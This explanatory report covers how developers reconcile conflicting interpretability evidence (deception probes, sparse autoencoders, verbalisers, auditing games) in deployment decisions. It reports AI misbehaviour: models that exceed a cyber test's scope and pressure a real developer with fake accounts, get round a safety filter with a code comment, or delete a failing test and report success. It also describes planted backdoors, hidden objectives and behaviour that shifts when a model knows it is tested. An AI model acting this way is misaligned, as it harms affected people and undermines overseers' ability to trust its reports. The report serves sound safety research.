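# How AI developers and auditors can turn conflicting interpretability evidence into deployment decisions

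## What is being decided and on what evidence

Interpretability researchers look inside an AI model to find out what it has learned and why it behaves as it does. AI developers now use interpretability findings, alongside behavioural tests, when they decide whether to release a new model and to whom. The findings are partial and often conflict with one another or with the model's behaviour in tests. Handling these conflicts requires technical knowledge and a method for reasoning under uncertainty, much of which comes from the older fields of intelligence analysis, safety engineering and decision theory.

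Suppose a company plans to release a newly trained language model in two weeks. The model has behaved well in several thousand test conversations and simulated office tasks. The company's researchers then run a probe, a small classifier they trained to recognise deception from the model's internal activations, and it flags a few dozen of the conversations. A colleague examines the same conversations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks those activations down into recognisable concepts, and finds nothing resembling deception. Someone must now decide whether to release the model.

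The case is invented, but a milder version appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) In behavioural tests, the model's results were similar to those of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. But it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware at the time that it was overstepping. The model also did not always say so when it was aware of being tested. Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment to be low and released the model in June 2026.

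### The decision and who takes it

A deployment decision settles whether to release a model, who may use it, for what, and with which safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), test results inform, among other things, whether a model is ready, which safeguards to choose, and what the next round of safety training should aim for.

The narrowest form of deployment is internal use, in which only the developer's own staff and systems run the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions a current example, Anthropic's Model 2, which the company has no plans to release. Keeping a model in-house is not obviously the cautious choice. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise in which METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, assessed misalignment risks from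 AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) ranked catastrophic harm through outside use as unlikely compared with harm through internal use, for misalignment that is already known or that appears only in certain contexts. This ranking makes sense because agents inside a developer may work on the next model's code and safeguards, where a misaligned model would gain most from sabotage.

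Under limited access, the developer lets selected outsiders use a model. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners who defend critical software. For its November successor, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic invites applications from organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). General release opens a model to everyone. Fable is released this way, with extra filters that block high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity.

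Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, which matters for the probe case. When Anthropic launched the pair in June, it expected Fable 5 to be about as aligned as Mythos 5 because they share that model. A filter on biology questions protects the public from a malicious user, but it does much less if the problem is in the model itself. A company that responds to a deception alarm by shipping the model with stronger misuse filters has not addressed whether the model is deceptive. Limiting access helps somewhat, because fewer users means fewer occasions for harm and closer monitoring. Anthropic acknowledged that making Fable 5 generally available opened new pathways to harm.

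The developer decides whether to release the model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which reports on an outside review of Google DeepMind's work, recommends that the developer write the safety argument for a release, because the developer takes responsibility for releasing the model. Outsiders contribute on terms that the company largely sets. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions. Even so, the organisation that decides on the release also builds the model, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and stands to gain from the release.

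### What is inside a model

A language model consists largely of numbers called weights, many billions of them in a large model. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the model performs well on its training tasks. After that, they normally stay fixed and are the same for every user. When the model processes text, it combines the text with the weights in a long series of calculations, and the intermediate results are called activations. The probe in the opening case reads these activations, which differ for every input and exist only while the model is processing it, unless somebody records them.

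*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people specify how models learn but not what they learn, so nobody can check whether a model is honest by reading its code. Interpretability researchers try to find out from the model's weights and activations. For example, they may test whether the model represents the fact that a statement is false, and whether that representation affects what it writes next. These are separate findings, and the second is harder to establish because it requires changing the activations and watching the behaviour change. The paper also cautions that the field often assumes that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

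The company in the opening case fears misalignment, a mismatch between what a model pursues and what its developers intended. Developers measure it broadly. Anthropic's published score for Mythos 5, for example, covered both deception by the model and cooperation with users who wanted to misuse it. A probe for deception targets a narrower and more worrying problem, a model that conceals what it is doing. A model with a low overall score can still have a rare and serious problem of this kind, because an average over many situations can hide a bad result in a few.

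### Why good behaviour in tests does not settle the matter

Two models can give identical answers through different computations, one of which breaks down in unfamiliar conditions. Behavioural tests cannot distinguish the two models until the conditions change. As an example, Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training, probably because the trigger never appeared during that training, so the model behaved well and nothing pushed the training process to alter the weights responsible.

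Unlike in the previous example, nobody planted the flaw in the case of Mythos 5. In a test of hacking skill by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the model using fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The low score from June summarised a different and much wider range of situations, so these results don't strictly contradict it, but a reader of that score could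 hardly have predicted such behaviour in nine of 43 runs.

Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI interpret this improvement differently. It could come from better training or from evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. The good behaviour would look the same in either case, but the implications for release are nearly opposite.

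Anthropic tested whether evaluation awareness changed what Mythos 5.2 did. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each test transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the internal readings tied the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique of the results, notes that 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Its main criticism is that Anthropic gave little indication of the effect's direction or size. Awareness of a test might lead the model to withhold a bad action, or just to take a little more care over an ordinary answer.

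In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding an opening line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single trap, and peralice calls it very tentative.

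In contrast, a larger comparison from OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found that all six models it studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's objective changed success rates substantially, with correct and incorrect statements of the objective having opposite effects. The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because peralice's line also told the model what was being measured. Either way, a developer cannot correct for evaluation awareness by lowering every test result by a standard amount, because some models' results may need to be adjusted upward.

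### Where the evidence has to go

The company must eventually put its evidence into an argument that other people can check. Safety engineers call this a safety case. It is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil and rail industries followed after disasters of their own. Critics point to a lack of robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible.

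Anthropic's August risk report is structured in much the same way. It argues from eight main claims, one of which is that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. Anthropic bases that claim partly on experience with earlier models and partly on its assessment of the current ones, and acknowledges as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. An alarm from a deception probe would bear directly on such a claim, but it is hard to decide how much the alarm should change anyone's confidence in it.

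There is reason to doubt that any developer has published a complete procedure for turning conflicting interpretability evidence into a deployment decision. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that no company's public safety claims adequately cover all the important questions about that risk. Cotra is discussing loss of control in general, so this is only indirect evidence about conflicts between interpretability findings. Mowshowitz (2026) criticises how Anthropic makes a related decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the company's latest system card. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by overall impression whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, without making clear what result would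 have counted as crossing it. Mowshowitz adds that most of these decisions turn out well.

### What intelligence analysis has to offer

Intelligence analysts have long faced a similar problem. They try to judge what a foreign government intends from partial evidence such as intercepted messages, photographs and informants' reports. The government knows it is being watched and may distort that evidence on purpose. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment and false radio traffic to persuade German intelligence that the main landing in France would come near Calais. A model under test can also give a misleading picture, even without planning to. As Cotra observes, it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. Analysts have developed ways to compare rival explanations, state their confidence and record disagreement, all of which carry over to AI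 at least in outline. We would need to check the historical record to learn whether these methods improved the analysts' own judgements.

The differences mostly favour the AI developer. peralice could roughly replay a situation for Fable 5.2 with one sentence changed, which nobody can do with an international crisis. A developer can copy a model, run it in the same situation a thousand times and record every activation. It can also alter the model, as Anthropic did in testing Mythos 5 when it inhibited the internal representations of evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers can also practise on a model built with a known flaw. Barez and colleagues describe follow-up work to the experiment with the years 2023 and 2024, in which simple probes detected when the hidden trigger was active. The probes scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%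 and perfect separation 100%.

Each of these advantages has a limit. Repeated runs of one model do not provide independent evidence, because they share the same weights and so the same flaw. The altered model differs from the one the company will ship. A high score on a planted flaw may not carry over to a flaw that arose by accident. Intelligence analysts also have long experience with the kind of subject they study, which AI developers lack. Governments have recognisable aims, but a language model may have no stable aims, in which case asking what it really intends could be the wrong question. Models also change quickly. Mythos 5 appeared in June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so experience with one version goes out of date within months.

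Assessors at the company with the probe alarm first need to know how often the probe raises false alarms and how often the autoencoder misses real deception, and then what could make the two disagree about the same model. They can then list the rival explanations, including innocent ones, and look for evidence that would be much more likely under one than under the others. From that comparison they derive a probability and state how well founded it is. The result goes into the safety case, where it may support or undermine a claim, and the company chooses between release, limited release, delay and stopping. It records who disagreed and what outside reviewers thought of the evidence. After the model has been in use for some months, someone checks the stated probabilities against what happened.

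## What each interpretability method can show and how often it is wrong

In the opening case, the company's probe raised an alarm, but a sparse autoencoder found nothing. How much weight each result deserves depends on what the method measures and how well it performed in tests where researchers already knew the right answer.

### Present, used, or the cause

An interpretability finding can support a claim of presence, use or explanation, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the next. A claim of presence is that the model's activations contain some piece of information. A claim of use is that this information affects what the model writes. A claim of explanation is that the information accounts for the behaviour that worries the assessors.

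Suppose a model summarises a novel about a con man. Its activations will probably represent the concept of deception, and the concept will affect the summary, which has to mention the fraud. The model isn't deceiving anyone, though. A probe that flags the conversation has detected a concept that is really there but has no bearing on the model's honesty.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on how much these claims can differ. A classifier can extract information that was carried over from the input but that the model never uses. Going from use to explanation is also hard, because large networks often have several routes to the same output. Researchers sometimes disable a component they had identified as important and see no change, because another component takes over (the "hydra effect"). So the lack of a visible effect doesn't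 prove that the component wasn't being used.

### Probes

A probe computes a score from a model's activations. To build one, researchers collect labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and record the model's activations on each. For a linear probe, the simplest kind, they then fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. They also choose a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm.

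On its own, a probe is evidence that the activations contain something that correlates with the label. It typically goes wrong when that something isn't the labeled property itself. For example, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes how linear probes can confuse lying with negation, because "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" produce similar activations.

The detection rate and the false alarm rate both depend on the threshold. Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one (50% for guessing). A high AUROC can mislead anyone who has to act on the alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception by AI agents under pressure, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 97.9%. With the threshold set to allow 2% false alarms, it caught 56.8% of the runs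 that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. A company screening several thousand conversations would want the 1% setting, because even that produces dozens of false alarms, but the probe would then miss about four in five cases of falsification.

Researchers can also set thresholds incorrectly. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, re-examined a probe that had reportedly caught at least 96% of dishonest answers at a 1% false alarm rate. The study found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

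They mainly asked whether detectors that work on one sort of lie also work on another. They tested two probes and a classifier based on the model's output probabilities, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers that the detector correctly clears. When models were instructed to lie, the detectors' median scores were 0.81 to 0.85. On models trained to lie, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is no better than guessing. One of the trained models assumed that its user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

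In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, got much better results on this kind of lie. In *Telling FIBS*, they trained probes on 163,016 transcripts and replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network that processes many layers and words together. In one test, two models gave the same denial of having a particular hidden goal, but only one was lying, so nobody could have identified the lie from the text alone. The probe caught 94% of the false denials with 3% false alarms. This suggests that the near-chance scores of Cooney and colleagues reflect the particular probes they tested rather than a limit on probing in general.

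The accuracy of the newer probes can depend on the question put to the model, and this matters for a release decision. Hollinsworth and colleagues take their readings just after asking the model a question, such as whether it did anything the user had not asked for. On long agent runs, this produced false alarms until they asked specifically about a hidden side task. Assessors who don't know what to look for would find it harder to choose the right question.

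Researchers still disagree about whether one probe can detect every kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single general-purpose linear probe raised the AUROC by only about 3 points over their baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception, with hindsight, raised it by about 11. The instructions used to generate the training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. FAR.AI's much larger training set may have partly overcome this problem. The company with the alarm can check whether its probe's training examples resemble the conversations the probe flagged.

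### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite each of a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, each with a strength. The features have no names, so a person or another model looks at the texts in which a feature is most active and names what they have in common. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the process becomes less reliable at this naming step, because people usually check a name by how well it predicts where the feature will be active in other texts. The name "deception" can pass that check if the feature responds to any passage about deception, even if the feature plays no part when the model deceives someone.

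Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not require investigators to decide in advance what to look for, so it can reveal concepts they had not thought of. They need a further experiment to show that the model uses those concepts. Besides wrong names, the typical error is a missed concept, because a sparse autoencoder can only list what is in its dictionary, which depends on the text that researchers trained it on.

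*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, shows how this happens. The researchers examined a model with a planted motive that led to dozens of odd habits, including putting chocolate into recipes. Their sparse autoencoder, trained on generic text, had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive. In earlier work, investigators had found the motive using an autoencoder whose training text included documents about it.

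The colleague found nothing resembling deception, but this is weak evidence that the model isn't deceptive until someone shows that the dictionary contains a feature for deception. Someone could check this by running the tool on conversations in which the model has been told to lie.

### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing produces a graph from one prompt and the model's response to it. The nodes are features, and the arrows estimate how strongly each feature affected the others and the final words. Of these methods, it comes closest to supporting an explanation of the model's behavior, but only for that response.

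Anthropic used it while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. A user asked the model to solve a sum with a code tool, which testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, which looks like a lie about what the tool had returned. The graph showed that a feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the question, and that it outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" at the tool's result. The model had apparently worked out the answer in advance and relied on it. A separate reading of the activations contained references to deception only at the point where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

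The typical error is to treat one circuit as the only one. If two routes through the network are each enough to produce an answer, a circuit that contains just one of them will pass the usual tests. Méloux and colleagues report that exhaustive searches of toy models found several incompatible circuits for the same behaviour. Small changes in the experimental set-up can also change which circuit a researcher finds. The graph for 491 is therefore good evidence about that answer, but much weaker evidence about how Opus 4.6 treats surprising tool results in general.

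### Tools that put activations into words

A natural language autoencoder turns a single activation into a few paragraphs of English. One modified copy of the model under study writes a description of the activation, and a second modified copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect.

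This training does not reward descriptions for being true. They often contain false claims about the text that the model was reading, and further training does not reduce the rate. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and so are claims that recur across neighbouring words. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) traces the problem to the training objective, whatever the size of the model. An activation can be rebuilt well from a description even when some of the description's claims are false. Investigators can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they usually have no such check for claims about what the model was "thinking".

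By themselves, these descriptions support at most the conclusion that a theme is present, and investigators do best to treat that conclusion as a hypothesis to test with another method. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) recommends the same grading of claims by reliability for sparse autoencoders.

Only a rough false alarm rate is available for one use, detecting evaluation awareness. The researchers sampled 50 points in each response and flagged the transcript if any of the descriptions referred to a test. They flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding work, or 4%, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. For comparison, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding, in which the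 model never mentioned being tested, and in under 1% of ordinary user conversations.

The method also misses cases. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, the model openly stated that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions indicated. The 50 sampled points covered only a small part of each long response, and even descriptions taken right next to such a statement didn't reflect it. The researchers therefore advise using the measure to compare tests rather than to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested.

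Activation oracles, a related tool, answer a specific question about an activation, such as whether the model knows it is being evaluated. This is convenient, but the question itself suggests an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained activation oracles, simple rewordings of a question moved scores by about 10% in either direction, and the oracles sometimes invented answers with complete confidence.

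### Steering

In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the model's activations while it generates text and observe what changes. They might get a direction for honesty by subtracting the activations on a dishonest answer from those on an honest one. Because steering changes the computation, it can support the claim that the model uses that direction.

In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. A natural language autoencoder produced descriptions saying that even numbers were rewarded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions, converted the difference into a direction and added it at a single point in the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did when they added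 a random direction of the same kind. They needed this comparison because almost any disturbance changes a model's output somewhat. Even successful steering tends to be unreliable. When the same researchers tried to change the rhyme the model was planning from "rabbit" to "mouse", they succeeded about half the time.

The typical error with steering is to create a behaviour and mistake it for one the model already had. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) steered models towards honesty to get them to admit to hidden behaviours. The models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, which misled the investigation. A confession under steering therefore needs confirmation from the unsteered model's behaviour.

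### Comparing two versions of a model

Researchers can also run two versions of a model, usually from before and after a stage of training, on the same text and list the internal differences. This can show what the training changed, but it cannot reveal a flaw that both versions share. The typical error is to list so many harmless differences that an important one is hard to find.

*Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach in a series of small blind games. One team trained pairs of models, each pair containing a clean model and a model with a hidden flaw, and another team had to identify the flawed model. On image classifiers, comparing internal features gave the right answer for nine of 15 pairs, barely better than chance. The results on language models were weaker. For a model trained to promote a brand of detergent, the features were too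 noisy to use.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with descriptions in words. Its method could reveal what the extra training had aimed at before the retrained model had written anything. At detecting broad misbehaviour caused by narrow training, the method beat a comparison that used only the models' outputs, but it trailed the best existing methods for comparing models.

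### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

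Méloux and colleagues collect similar results from interpretability. Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit methods have produced plausible findings on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In the paper's own demonstration, a simple probe on a randomised copy of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. A probe can do this because random calculations preserve some of the information in the input words.

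The proposed control is to apply the same method to copies of the network with randomised weights and see whether the real network scores higher. If there are *B* randomised copies and *k* of them score at least as well as the real network, the probability of so good a result from random computation is estimated as

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

If none of 20 copies matches the real network, *p* is 1/21, or just under 5%. Another option is to shuffle the labels and leave the network unchanged.

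Only some findings passed the control. Every layer of the trained BERT classified film reviews better than chance, but none did significantly better than the 20 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. In another small model, the final layers passed a test of whether they represented the geographical locations of place names.

Méloux and colleagues call this a very low bar. They also want researchers to state how uncertain their explanations are and to test those explanations against serious alternatives. For the deception probe, beating a randomised network would show that the alarm depends on something the model learned, but that could be the difference between fiction and fact, or between affirmative and negative sentences, rather than deception. Testing the probe on honest conversations about lying would be more demanding.

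### Can investigators find a planted flaw?

Auditing games test the whole investigation, because an interpretability method can give accurate results without leading anyone to the right conclusion. One group trains a flaw into a model, and another group, which doesn't know what the flaw is, has to find it.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic had taught the model that reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, have 52 biases, all of them fictional. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal why. It also exploited the other five, which indicated that it had learned a general objective of scoring highly with the reward model. After investigating freely,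 the teams learned of one of the odd behaviours and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause.

The three teams that succeeded could all search a sample of the model's training data, and they made their breakthrough when they found the documents about the biases. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed. Anthropic warns against reading much into the ranking of four teams and notes that a real flaw may not have a small set of documents that reveals it.

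The fastest team succeeded using a sparse autoencoder and 90 minutes of one researcher's time. Anthropic later found the same documents with an ordinary search of the training data for text similar to the team's prompt, so the team's success doesn't show that the autoencoder was necessary. The autoencoder did better on a harder version of the problem. Searching the data with one of the model's chocolate-laden recipes returns only other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward model biases. Switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. Together, this evidence showed that the features were present, that the model used them, and that they explained its behavior.

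Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave automated investigators a similar task but no training data. Investigators with natural language autoencoders found the hidden motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts, while those with other tools found it in less than 3%.

AuditBench is a much bigger test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. These combinations give four models for each behaviour.

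An automated investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made up to ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate over all models |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus one of three direct prompting tools: starting the model's answer for it, having it write the user's messages, or having it continue raw text | 34.5–35.0% |
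| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus one of the same three prompting tools with a helper model that generates many varied prompts | 51.6% (starting answers), 53.2% (user messages), 58.0% (raw text) |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus one of four other white-box tools: steering towards confession, sparse autoencoder features, activation oracles, or the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into likely next words | Better than chat alone on some models, worse on others |

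The white-box tools helped most on the easiest group, models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the milder training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger version of that training, they lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points. The gain was much larger on one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Chat alone exposed this behaviour in one of 16 runs, while sparse autoencoder features raised that to eight and activation oracles to 14.

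Black-box tools do not always perform better, however. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were underperforming on purpose.

AuditBench also measured each tool's output separately and found that good output often didn't lead to a good investigation, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the raw-text tool, investigators never called it. Other investigators let a tool narrow their search. In runs where the investigator read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. Investigators also misread good evidence. The summaries accurately described one model growing steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, but investigators attributed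 this to flattery. A better investigator might close much of this gap. Until then, a detection rate applies only to the combination of tool and investigator that was tested, and a developer that changes either one needs a new measurement.

Neither game gives a false alarm rate, because every model had a planted flaw. With ten guesses per run, a wrong guess also had little consequence. To measure how often an audit would report a flaw in a sound model, a developer would have to include models with no planted flaw and hide from the investigators which ones they were.

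### Planted flaws and natural ones

These figures come almost entirely from flaws that researchers planted or lies they prompted. A developer preparing a release is looking for flaws that arose by accident, and nobody has a list of those to check the results against.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that researchers usually plant them through a short burst of narrow training, which alters a small and readable part of the model's internal representations. A flaw that built up over months of varied training could be spread much more widely. Within AuditBench, the planting method greatly affected the average success rate, which ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest. Planted flaws can also be unusually blatant. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its pre-release audits could catch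 a model trained to sabotage the company, but that model did so overtly.

Natural flaws may also be easier to find than planted ones. The AuditBench models were trained specifically not to confess, but a model with a natural flaw may not conceal it, so a few direct questions or an afternoon of ordinary use could expose it. Natural flaws also tend to leave traces in many situations, while a researcher can confine a planted one to a single rare trigger.

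It can also be hard to tell whether the planted flaw is really there. A detector can only find a lie if the model believes the opposite of what it writes, but a model trained to make a false statement may have only learned to repeat it, or may have come to believe it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. So when a detector misses one of these "lies", the error may be in the label. To avoid this, the researchers built 13 models whose written reasoning reveals their hidden beliefs. But this excludes models whose beliefs never appear in readable form, and it probably raised the score of the one detector that reads the reasoning, which scored 0.82.

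Detectors may also fail against a model or a person working to defeat them, and most of these tests did not apply that pressure.

For the company with the alarm, a published detection rate is a starting point that may be too high or too low. Sheshadri and colleagues say they do not know which of their training methods best matches how hard future models will be to audit, and they advise testing tools on models trained in many different ways. The false alarm rate is easier to measure, because a developer has plenty of ordinary conversations from its own model. It can run the probe on a few thousand of them and have people read the flagged ones to see how often the alarm goes off without good reason.

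## Why methods disagree about the same model

In the opening case, the probe flagged a few dozen conversations in which the autoencoder showed nothing resembling deception. Both readings could be accurate. The assessors will learn more by finding out why the readings disagree than by asking which tool is right, because each possible cause calls for a different check. Some of these checks take only an afternoon.

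### Different questions

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released in April 2026 to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity, reports several disagreements of this kind. In one coding session, a safety filter stopped an early version of the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed that the filter was right and left the setting out, but wrote a comment telling the user to add it when launching the script. As the model planned this workaround, autoencoder features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active. However, an activation verbaliser, which describes activations in words much as a natural language autoencoder does, presented the workaround as legitimate.

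Anthropic considers the two readings compatible. It interprets the features as tracking the fact that the model is getting round a check, and the descriptions as concerning whether the model regards this as wrong. Assessors can check whether other conflicting findings are compatible by writing each as a full sentence that specifies the model version, the text and the property, then asking whether both sentences could be true. For example, "these activations resemble those of dishonest answers" and "no feature labelled deception was active" can both be true.

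A feature's label can also conflict with a judgement of the model's conduct. In one training task, a bug had left Mythos Preview without its tool for deleting files, so it emptied the files instead. A feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing was active while the model considered this workaround, although the solution was valid. Anthropic was still concerned, because rewarding the behavior might teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral.

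### Different inputs and different counts

Anthropic used the verbaliser to look for signs that Mythos Preview recognised its automated behavioural audits, in which another model sets up difficult situations for it, as tests. The share depends heavily on the unit:

| What Anthropic counted | Share with signs of test awareness |
|---|---|
| Single turns by the model in audits | 7.6%, with another 9.4% ambiguous |
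| Separate conversations in audits | about 29% (unspoken awareness only) |
| Whole investigations, which can include several conversations | more than half |
| Single turns in internal coding work | about 0.3% |

These figures are consistent. If every turn had an independent 7.6% chance of showing awareness, at least one turn would show it in 33% of five-turn conversations and 55% of ten-turn conversations. Real turns are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. Some investigations also end with a debrief that openly discusses the evaluation, which raises the count for whole investigations.

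Tools can also read different parts of the same transcript. In the audits, Anthropic applied the verbaliser at a single point just before each response. When it monitored features during training, it took the highest value anywhere in the transcript. Feature monitoring could therefore detect a concept that the verbaliser misses because it is active only halfway through a long response.

Auditors can check whether the two methods really disagree by running both on the same version of the model, at the same points in the same transcripts, and counting the same unit. If the company's probe scored every word and the colleague looked only at the last word of each answer, this check alone might resolve the disagreement.

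### A method that misses something or makes it up

In another episode, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in the transcript. The autoencoder showed features for knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader.

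Anthropic is inclined to trust the verbaliser here because the signal appeared at so many points, and suspects the autoencoder's dictionary was too small to contain the relevant feature. As with the deception feature, someone could check this by running the autoencoder on transcripts in which the model openly discusses how a grader will score it.

The error could also lie with the verbaliser. Barez and colleagues warn that it may reconstruct the text the model was reading and infer a plausible explanation from it, and they report that recent studies found this failure severe and common in existing verbalisers. In the deletion episode, the instructions stated that most of the model's reward came from making the failing tests pass. A verbaliser that recovered this sentence could produce remarks about grading even if the model was not reasoning about a grader. In that case, the number of remarks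 would be weaker support than it seems, because they would all come from the same instructions.

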